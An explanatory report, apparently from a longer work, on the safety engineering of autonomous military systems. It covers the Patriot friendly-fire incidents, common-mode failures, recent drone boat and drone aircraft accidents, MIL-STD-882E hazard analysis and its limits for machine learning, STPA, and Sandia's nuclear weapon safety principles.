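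The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A person approved the shot, but almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the machine they were supposed to be checking. They could correct a classification error only if they had other information or the skill to question what the screen showed. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) suggests that this skill had faded. According to the briefing, Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the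 skills for keeping track of all the aircraft around them "have atrophied".

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), a Washington think tank. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

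The board thought that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not Iraq, where nine enemy missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights. When missiles are so rare compared with friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. One that recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones. At one mistake in 1,000 flights, it would raise 41 false alarms, more than four-fifths of the total. The Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft among eleven targets.

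A crew that trusts such alarms will fire on friendly aircraft, but if it checks them and usually finds nothing, it may respond more slowly to the next one, even when that is a real missile. This slowing is called alarm fatigue. Training can shift people from one error towards the other, but reducing both requires better information. The board therefore recommended repairing the encrypted identification system and sharing data between air-defence systems, as well as giving operators more control. The identification system had already performed badly in many exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix.

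### How much damage before someone can stop it

Neither accident would have surprised anyone who expects people to make mistakes. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, concentrated instead on what happens after the first mistake. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do, once it has started to fail, before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task and surroundings are and on how long the correction takes. For a weapon it can be written roughly as

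damage potential = harm per wrong attack × wrong attacks per minute × minutes until correction

Scharre describes three arrangements that differ mainly in how long a failure can continue before a person stops it. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised weapon continues unless somebody intervenes. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can observe and intervene in time. Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every 20 seconds. If it needs approval for each attack, an alert operator can stop it after the first. If a supervisor takes two minutes to understand the problem and halt it, it makes six attacks. If nobody can contact it, it may continue until it runs out of ammunition.

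The Patriot crew approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado, which weakens any claim that a human in the loop prevents errors. Scharre claims only that the person provides a chance to halt the weapon "before further damage is done", and assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions. An autonomous weapon could therefore make fewer mistakes on average than a supervised one and still carry a greater risk of disaster.

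### One hundred copies

Using copies of the same machine can increase the damage further, because a single cause can make several of them fail together. This is called a common-mode failure. Suppose 100 machines go on a mission and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 whether the causes are unrelated or all the machines share one flaw, because expected values add in both cases. But the distribution of failures is very different.

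| | Unrelated causes | One fully shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fail | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$ | 1% |

If each of 100 machines has a 1% chance of failing on a mission, and they fail for unrelated reasons, a commander who sends five spares will almost always have enough. Spares with the same flaw don't help, because they fail along with the rest. Even if a shared flaw accounts for only a tenth of each machine's risk, all 100 will fail together about once in 1,000 missions.

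The fleet with the shared flaw also looks more reliable. It completes 99 of every 100 missions without losing a machine, while the other fleet loses at least one machine on nearly two-thirds of its missions. After seeing a few dozen trials without a loss, a buyer could easily prefer the fleet whose machines can all fail at once.

Machines that share a flaw fail together only if they meet its trigger at the same time. All of Uber's 2017 Volvo test cars ran the same software as the one in Tempe, but they rarely faced similar pedestrians at the same moment. Simultaneous failure is more likely in a swarm under the same jamming signal or a fleet that has just downloaded a faulty update. Opponents also look for triggers deliberately. A flaw that normally causes failure 1 per cent of the time can cause it almost every time once an enemy knows how to trigger it. Scharre lists hacking and manipulation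 by an enemy among the possible causes of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack their own side.

An advantage of shared software is that engineers can correct a fault in every copy after one accident, whereas retraining thousands of drivers is slow and unreliable.

### Tight coupling and opposing machines

Scharre draws on the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in a 1984 book after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow singled out two properties of systems, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily observe. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so quickly, or so directly, that nobody has time to step in. When a system has both properties, small faults will occasionally combine into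 an accident that no single safety control was designed to stop. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

The Tornado's loss fits the pattern. The aircraft could have survived a silent transponder, missing codes, late-arriving radio equipment or broad criteria alone, but not all four together when there was only a minute to decide. The theory also predicts that adding safety devices can create new interactions. Uber, for example, found that two radar systems in the same car might interfere with each other.

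Opposing autonomous systems could become tightly coupled even though no one designed them as one system. Suppose two navies program their patrol boats to answer a threatening move with a slightly stronger one. If each boat reacts in half a second, they can exchange ten moves in five seconds, while an officer on either side is still reading the first alert. Each navy can test its own boats thoroughly, but not against the other's software, which is secret and may have changed recently. Scharre warns that accidents with autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation in a crisis.

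### The case for automation and for disciplined organisations

People also make many fatal mistakes. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB counted 36,560 deaths on American roads in 2018 and said human error was directly linked to the large majority. It said automated driving and collision-avoidance technology could significantly reduce crashes. The count does not prove that software would drive better, because it leaves out the crashes that human drivers avoided. But in Tempe, the Volvo's ordinary emergency braking, another automatic system, was the best candidate for preventing the death.

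The Patriot's record in Iraq also includes successes. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Requiring long deliberation before each launch might have saved the two aircraft but might also have let a missile through. A comparison between human and automatic control has to include both kinds of loss.

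Another reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who from the 1980s studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. These were complex and often tightly coupled, yet had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to imply. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations. They trained constantly, reported small errors before they grew, and kept people and equipment in reserve. They also let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank, so that even a junior sailor could halt landings on a carrier's flight deck.

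Uber's self-driving division did little of this. The NTSB found that it had no corporate safety plan and applied some of its existing policies only sporadically. After the crash, the division put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also changed the frequency of its own radars, which had interacted with the Volvo's in an unforeseen way, so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

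The two theories are hard to test against each other, since a long run without accidents could reflect discipline or luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found enough close calls to favour Perrow's theory, even in an organisation famous for its discipline. Carrier crews improve by repeating much the same operations for years, which is harder to do with autonomous systems. An operator whose machine gets new software every few weeks has to relearn what it does, and may have no experienced colleague to ask.

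### Military trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent accidents in US military trials involved software, communication and people in different combinations.

| Accident | Software | Communication | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone boats stop working, May 2025 | Boats rejected their inputs and went to idle | None reported | Sailors said the company's representatives had misguided the military |
| Drone boat capsizes its towboat, June 2025 | Autonomy mode came on during the tow | Breakdown between the boat's own systems and the added autonomy software | Operator on the dock released a safety lock by mistake |
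| Two drone boats collide, July 2025 | Glitch left one boat stationary | The same kind of breakdown | Human error, unspecified |
| Uncrewed fighter crashes, April 2026 | Autopilot miscalculated weight and balance | None reported | None reported |

Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* gives a second-hand account of the May incident, drawn from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). In a US Navy exercise with 30 drone boats that relied on software from the defence company Anduril, boats went idle. Idling is a common safe response when a machine cannot determine what to do, but these boats drifted and became a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews spent the night towing them in. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

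The towing accident happened in a California harbour on 23 June. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine, but did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), in a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, gives a fuller account of the episode, which lasted three minutes. Someone on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone boat's autonomy mode. In that mode the drone had to stay 80 metres from all other objects, which it could not do while tied to another vessel. It sped up, slowed down and swerved until the towboat capsized. The captain had no way to take control and went into the water. The drone then turned towards him, and another towboat moved between them.

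The operator made an error, but the design also contributed to this failure. One mistaken message was enough to remove the safeguard, and the person in danger had no warning of the change and no way to reverse it. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

A few weeks later, one drone boat stalled during another Navy test. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit it at speed and vaulted over its deck. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) attributes both this and the June accident to software failures and human error, including the communication breakdowns in the table. Its source was one anonymous person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment. The causes of the collision are therefore less certain than the collision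 itself, which Reuters confirmed from video.

A prototype YFQ-42A, a fighter drone that the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed jets, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring no one. Its maker, General Atomics, blamed the autopilot for miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company's president told Steve Trimble of Aviation Week that its standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, but that the drone used a new one, built for sharper manoeuvres, with only about 43 flights (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The older autopilot's record therefore gave little assurance that the new one was free of faults.

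None of these accounts attributes an accident to a learned component misreading a scene. Four accidents, known mostly through the press, cannot establish how common each cause is, but they show that boats and aircraft could still be lost in many ways even with better recognition software. Flight tests of the YFQ-42A resumed in May. Air Force colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported accepting risk in testing "instead of operational risk". This reasoning is strongest when a test endangers only the machine, as the flight that crashed apparently did, whereas the June boat trial also put the towboat captain at risk.

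## How do engineers identify hazards in advance?

General Atomics discovered the fault in its autopilot when it lost an aircraft. Engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, to find such faults while the system is still being designed. For US military equipment, they follow MIL-STD-882E, the standard that defines "hazard" and "mishap". It has one procedure for hardware and another for software, but neither works well for learned components.

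This section uses the example of an autonomous survey boat, about ten metres long, that works in a harbour where people swim. One hazard is its propeller turning close to a person in the water.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

The Department of Defense divides safety work into eight steps, which teams may have to repeat. They write a safety plan, identify hazards, assess each risk, look for safety controls, apply the ones they choose and check that they work. Someone with the proper authority then accepts the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. The last step, watching for new hazards, continues until the system is scrapped.

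To assess a risk, engineers first choose a severity class. The critical class, one level below catastrophic, covers a permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. A marginal mishap makes someone miss at least one working day, or causes a loss of $100,000 to $1 million. Anything smaller is negligible. Engineers then choose a probability level and read the risk from a matrix.

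| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to happen at some point | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
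| Improbable: so unlikely that engineers can assume it won't happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The boat's propeller could kill a swimmer, so engineers classify that mishap as catastrophic. If they judge its probability to be remote, they rate the risk as serious, and a representative of the boat's future users must agree before an official accepts the risk.

A "remote" risk for one boat is less reassuring across a fleet. According to a talk hosted by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, an earlier edition of the standard put the probability of a remote mishap between one in a million and one in a thousand for each item. At the upper end, a navy with 1,000 boats should expect one such death. A committee took the one-in-a-million threshold from the munitions world, where it had seemed out of reach, according to the same talk. This line between a serious and a medium risk of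 death is therefore a convention and was not derived from how much harm the public would tolerate.

Engineers must look for safety controls in a fixed order of preference. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, for example by replacing the propeller with a water jet that has no exposed blades (though its intake would need its own analysis). The second is to change the design to reduce the risk, such as by lowering the top speed, and the third is to add a device that interrupts the accident, such as an automatic engine cut-out. Alarms rank fourth, and signs, procedures and training rank last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on these last measures alone. Uber came close to doing that in Tempe when it left an operator to watch the road.

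### A separate route for software

Unlike a pump, which wears out at a rate engineers can measure, a programming error is present from the first day and has no effect until certain inputs trigger it. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out estimating it from historical data. For software, engineers therefore use the software's degree of control in place of the probability level. They combine it with severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5.

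| Control given to the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing else can reliably step in before harm occurs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
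| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much checking the software needs. At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 doesn't require code analysis, and index 3 doesn't require design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no analysis or tests. A programme that skips the work for index 1 has to record the software's contribution as a high risk. Its manager must then either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk.

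Suppose the boat's navigation software alone decides when to stop the engine, and no one could react in time if it failed. The software would be in category 1. Adding a proximity sensor wired directly to the engine might move it to category 2, but the index for a catastrophic mishap would still be 1. The team could leave out code analysis only if the software reached category 3, with several independent safeguards.

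### Where learned components do not fit

It is unclear what code analysis would involve for a neural network. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) examined this problem for the US Navy's ordnance safety office. With conventional software, engineers read the code and run tests to check whether each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Three test cases are enough for the rule "stop if an object is close and the boat is moving".

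The code of a neural network mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and processing a single image runs nearly all of it. A reviewer can confirm that the arithmetic is right, but the network's behaviour depends on parameters set in training, often millions of them, and a single parameter rarely corresponds to anything in the requirements. Engineers also can't test every input, because even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has $256^{100}$ possible versions, or more than $10^{240}$.

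Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that engineers probably cannot complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe. They recommend giving the software less control, aiming for category 3. This reduces the required checking but does not make the network more accurate, so it is sensible only if the other safeguards are independent.

Such safeguards can be hard to find. Nagy and Sivapragasam studied a fictional system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. Conventional software guides the robots along satellite-navigation waypoints, and an image-recognition network takes over for the final approach. Handing a package to the wrong person would be catastrophic, and some people nearby look much like the recipient. A safeguard would have to recognise the right person by some other means. Nagy and Sivapragasam warn that in many applications the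 AI is the only part of the system that examines the data.

The probability levels don't fit learned components either. A trained network whose parameters no longer change will normally give the same answer for the same image, so the chance of a miss depends on which images it receives. The probability of missing a swimmer is undefined until someone specifies a population of situations, including the harbours, the hours, the waves and how many swimmers wear dark caps. As with the detector in fog, the probability changes with the mix of scenes, so an engineer who cannot say how common fog will be has no basis for choosing a row in the matrix.

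The National Academies suggest dividing the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, then setting an accuracy target and a training-data requirement for each one. The boat's designers could then require a much lower error rate near a bathing beach than in an empty dock. The catalogue makes explicit the range of conditions the system is expected to meet, but the designers still have to identify that range correctly. The academies warn that the results depend on the training data varying in every way that matters, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

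### Revisions since 2012

The Department of Defense issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E on 27 September 2023 but kept the standard's basic procedure. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the change added civilian harm to the definitions and to the requirements that programmes must consider. It lists no edits to the risk tables and none about AI. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), shows this as the current version, and an Air Force safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still cited 882E in May 2026.

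Air Force staff had drafted a successor, 882F, by January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking" (quoted in Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). The draft included an unfinished criticality index for AI. Meanwhile, a joint working group looked for a civilian standard to adopt instead. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix.

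DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an online course for defence engineers that included a lesson on a criticality index for machine-learning functions before the standard, 882E, had been revised. In a separate briefing that month, they reported that specialists had found 62 gaps in 882E. The department would publish a revision, 882F, only if the working group recommended one and a higher council approved it.

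Engineers can also use guidance from individual military services. The Department of the Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) describes what programme offices can expect when they seek airworthiness approval for such functions. For the Navy, Nagy developed 14 checking tasks for AI, summarised by Green, that run from requirements to testing. Each task gives developers questions to answer about the function's safety. This partly fills the gap left by code review, but a developer who answers every question still hasn't examined how the network behaves on every input.

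### Starting from faulty parts

Engineers have to find hazards before they can rank them with the matrix. The National Academies list failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as one of the basic tools. In FMEA, engineers write down each way that each component can fail and trace the effects up to the whole machine. On the survey boat, a relay in the engine circuit could stick closed. The engine would then keep running after a stop command, and the boat could hit a swimmer. The team might add a second relay in series, so that either one can cut the power.

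Teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The product can mislead because failures of different severity can get the same result. For example, a stuck relay with scores of 9, 2 and 6 and a dirty camera lens with scores of 6, 9 and 2 both get 108, even though the relay is more likely to kill someone when it fails. For a learned detector, the frequency score has the same problem as the probability level in the matrix, because it depends on where the boat goes.

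Engineers have begun adapting FMEA to machine learning. A draft handbook from ECSS (2023), the body that writes standards for European space projects, includes a list of machine-learning failure modes and a sample analysis table. Green mentions proposals to apply FMEA to the training data, where a "failure" might be a mislabelled image or a missing type of boat. The classes of error described earlier, from accidental cues to poisoned data, could serve as a checklist for such tables.

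FMEA works best when harm begins with a part failing, and is less suited to accidents in which each part does what its designers specified. In Tempe, the one-second pause before braking worked as designed, so an engineer who listed only part failures would have had no reason to include it.

### Starting from unsafe commands

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first looks for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not anything has broken, and then asks what could cause them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method on the principle that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes its four steps for the US Army's aviation safety office. These steps can be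 applied to the survey boat's "stop engine" command.

Engineers first decide which losses matter, and to whom. Swimmers want to avoid injury, the port wants its channel clear and the owner wants the boat back. In Mutuel's example of an Army aircraft, the stakeholders include maintenance crews, pilot instructors and civilians, but not attackers, because the analysis isn't meant to protect what attackers value. For the boat, the team identifies two hazards: the moving hull or propeller comes too close to a person, and the boat drifts out of control near ships or rocks.

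Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what commands each component. A supervisor on shore sends missions to the navigation software, which sends commands to the engine controller, which runs the engine. Camera images, the boat's position and the speed of the propeller shaft travel back up as feedback.

In the third step, the team considers four ways in which the command could be unsafe.

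| "Stop engine" is ... | Dangerous situation | Result | Rule for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A swimmer is ahead | The boat runs the swimmer over | Order a stop whenever a person may be within stopping distance |
| Given when it is harmful | The boat is crossing in front of a ferry | It loses steering and drifts in the ferry's path | Do not stop in another vessel's path |
| Given too early, too late or out of sequence | The software hesitates for 10 seconds after the camera picks up a swimmer | The boat is still moving fast when it arrives | Order the stop within a fixed time |
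| Applied for too short or too long a time | The stop ends while the swimmer is beside the hull, or continues after the swimmer has left | The propeller restarts beside the swimmer, or the boat drifts onto rocks | Hold the stop until the water is clear, then restore power |

The time limit in the third row depends on how far the boat coasts. Water resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so after the engine stops, the speed $v$ falls with distance $x$ as

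$$v = v_0 e^{-kx}$$

Suppose the boat travels at 10 metres per second and $k$ is 0.02 per metre (both figures are invented). It needs $\ln(10)/0.02 \approx 115$ metres to slow to 1 metre per second. If the camera can detect a swimmer 150 metres ahead, the boat has 35 metres to spare, so the software must trigger the stop within 3.5 seconds. After a 10-second delay, only 50 metres would remain, and the boat would reach the swimmer at about 3.7 metres per second.

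The first two rules conflict if a swimmer is ahead while a ferry is approaching. Finding this conflict in advance lets engineers decide beforehand what the boat should do, perhaps turning away under power. A designer who assumed that stopping is always safe would have left that decision to chance. A stopped boat can itself become a hazard, as Anduril-equipped boats did when they went idle in a US Navy exercise in 2025.

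The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could arise. The software might fail to order a stop because its detector mistook the swimmer's head for a buoy. It might have discarded its record of the swimmer's past positions when the label changed, as Uber's software did. Or the detector might meet its requirement to find objects at least one metre across and still miss the swimmer, because nobody checked that requirement against the size of a head above water. The team also looks for reasons a correct command might have no effect. The engine controller might report "stopped" as soon as it receives the order, while the shaft is still turning.

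Engineers use these scenarios to write requirements and test cases, which they can enter in the 882E process. The method also covers human decisions, such as sending the mistaken message that unlocked a drone boat's autonomy mode during a tow in June 2025. That message was a command given when it was harmful, which the table prompts analysts to consider. An analyst might still not have thought of towing, because the table supplies the four headings but not the situations.

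Mutuel reports that applying STPA to a planned family of Army aircraft revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that span several specialties. The briefing doesn't count the hazards found or compare STPA with FMEA, so it is evidence that STPA is useful but not that it finds more hazards. Mutuel describes this type of analysis as a way forward but not a complete solution. The Department of Defense says in its testing guidebook that results may vary widely with the analysts' skill, and that STPA doesn't directly produce a probability or a severity. Engineers need another source for both to place a hazard in the 882E matrix.

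### What passes between people and machines

Analysts using STPA start with commands, but a person can also make a bad decision because of the information that a machine provides. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for teams of people and autonomous systems, in five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, each as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
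2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each of these points.
4. Rewrite the relevant ones for the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

To build the list in the third step, analysts examine the operator's intentions and the machine's output in each exchange. The operator may use the machine as its designers planned, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. For the output, analysts ask how often it is acceptable, whether the errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always produces the same answer. They also ask how much a small change in the input affects the output, how the machine handles uncertainty, and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the operating conditions.

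Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary airport, where an AI system recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, the recommendation might keep changing, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. They trace a recommendation that makes no sense back to two possible causes, which are data near the edge of the operating conditions and a sequence that changes with tiny differences in the input. They then trace it forwards to its effects on the controller, who may start ignoring the system or may accept recommendations without understanding them. The Patriot crew in 2003 similarly relied on a classification it had little means of checking when it fired.

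The method can also lead to simple remedies. If a display turns green above 50 per cent and red below it, a reading that hovers around 50 will make it flicker. The designer can make the display turn green at 55 and red only when the reading falls below 45. This stops the flicker but does not correct a wrong reading, and it adds a short delay, which may matter if the controller has only seconds to decide.

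Larwood and colleagues do not present their lists as complete, and they offer no fixed procedure for the tracing step because it depends on the system. They intend the method to supplement established safety and human-factors analysis. Their example shows how to use it, but finding out whether it catches problems that those analyses miss would require a trial on a real project.

### Estimating what the analysts missed

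Counting hazards is a crude way to compare methods. One team may list "boat hits swimmer" once, while another lists it separately for day, night, rain and fog, for a total of four. A fair comparison would give equally skilled teams the same design and amount of time, merge duplicate hazards and judge which findings matter.

Even the winning method would leave the number of undiscovered hazards unknown. Two teams working separately can make a rough estimate, using a technique that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other 30, with 24 in common. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total would be

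$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together the teams have found 46 different hazards, so about four would remain.

The estimate assumes that a hazard missed by one team is no harder than average for the other to find. But some hazards are hard for everyone to find, particularly if both teams trained in the same place or received the same description of how people will use the boat. The teams will miss the same hazards, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. Two teams that have never seen anyone tow the boat can agree perfectly and both leave out towing, even though the National Academies regard good agreement between independent teams as an important sign that requirements are valid.

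## Which safety controls come from national laboratories and nuclear engineering?

A design that protects only against the hazards listed in a hazard analysis may fail in an accident that nobody imagined. Nuclear weapon designers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, because no one can list every way a bomber might crash. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, adopted a goal called assured safety. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, describes this as a design that stays safe in any accident, even one its designers did not foresee.

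### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate when the president authorises it and never at any other time. These demands conflict, because any switch that blocks an accidental signal can also stick and block a genuine one. The US Army opposed an extra switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a personal essay by Weaver, a Sandia engineer.

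Suppose that each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a false signal in an accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking a genuine one. With $n$ independent switches in a row,

$$P(\text{accidental firing}) = (10^{-3})^n, \qquad P(\text{dud}) \approx n \times 10^{-3}$$

Three switches reduce the chance of accidental firing to one in a billion and raise the chance of a dud to 0.3 per cent. The safety gains multiply while the reliability losses only add up, which favours more switches as long as they fail independently.

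An accident in January 1961 showed how easily switches can fail together. A B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three. A single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. Weaver explains that many such switches were operated by a 28-volt supply from the aircraft, and a short circuit could also provide that voltage. Other devices sensed acceleration or air pressure, but a bomb that falls out by accident is exposed to much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

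Sandia then tested its components in fires and other harsh conditions. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and impacts forced switches closed. The safety engineers displayed the remains in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting defence officials.

### Four principles

Sandia's remedy was a set of design principles. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* lists them as isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence.

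Isolation means surrounding the parts that can cause a detonation with a barrier that keeps electrical energy out. The barrier needs a gateway, or the weapon could never work. The gateway is a switch called a stronglink, which is built to survive severe accidents.

Incompatibility means that the stronglink opens only for a signal that no accident is likely to produce. The signal is a pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. If a fault produced pulses at random, it would match an illustrative 24-pulse pattern once in $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) attempts. But real faults aren't random. A vibrating wire could easily send 24 short pulses in a row, so engineers also have to choose a pattern that doesn't occur naturally. A person has to enter the pattern that represents human intent, because the weapon does not store it.

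Inoperability protects against accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. Designers make one essential part, the weaklink, fail early and permanently, for example by melting. It must fail before the stronglink does. Suppose that a weaklink fails at 200°C and a stronglink at 500°C, and that a fire heats both by 50°C a minute from 20°C. The weaklink fails after 3.6 minutes and the stronglink after 9.6. But if the fire is nearer the stronglink and heats the weaklink by only 15°C a minute, the weaklink lasts 12 minutes, by which time the stronglink has already failed. Designers therefore try to put the two side by side.

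Independence means that a failure of one barrier doesn't make another more likely to fail. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) suggests creating it through differences in function, timing and physical location. In its timing example, one mechanical interlock takes 10 seconds to move. A second, which must operate after the first, locks again unless something uses it within 0.3 seconds. A brief jolt might release the second interlock but would end long before the first had moved.

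### One in a million, given the accident

The current numerical limits are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August 2026.

| Situation | Event to prevent | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, before the enabling signals arrive | Premature nuclear detonation | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
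| Accident or other abnormal conditions, before the enabling signals arrive | Premature nuclear detonation | One in a million per accident or exposure |
| The explosive goes off at a single point | Nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT | One in a million |

These limits are essentially the ones Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set in 1968. Weaver reports that it was often unclear whether earlier figures applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Some agencies had also relied on accidents being rare to meet their figures. Walske's accident limit assumes that a crash has already happened, so designers can't count careful piloting towards meeting it.

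The accident record cannot show that a weapon meets this limit. Donnell counts 32 US accidents in which explosives detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped, and none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. But even if one such accident in 100 caused a nuclear detonation, the chance of none in 32 accidents would be about 72 per cent ($0.99^{32}$). Donnell also says testing is not sufficient proof, because the tests destroy expensive hardware and no number of them could cover every possible accident. Sandia instead relies on physical properties that engineers can measure, such as a melting point, and combines several barriers.

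Brewer's arithmetic uses three safety subsystems, each with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Two of them protect the weapon in an accident, which gives one in a million, and the third brings the figure for normal conditions to one in a billion. A small shared weakness is enough to spoil this. If 1 per cent of each subsystem's failures come from a cause that defeats both, the chance that both fail in an accident is about

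$$10^{-3} \times 0.01 + (10^{-3})^2 = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or 11 times the limit. Engineers seldom have enough data to rule out a shared cause that rare. Brewer accepts that claims of independence then rest on judgement and wants analysts to give detailed technical reasons for them.

The order also covers work on the weapons, such as assembly and transport. At least two independent measures must interrupt every credible sequence of events that could lead to an unintended detonation, preferably one early and one late. The order ranks protections much as MIL-STD-882E does, but adds a preference for passive protection, such as a wall, over active protection, such as a sprinkler that has to detect a fire and switch on.

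The agreed principles were slow to enter service. Weaver reports that by 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended the new safety design, only half the weapons in the US stockpile had it, partly because refitting old weapons was expensive.

### The principles on a survey boat

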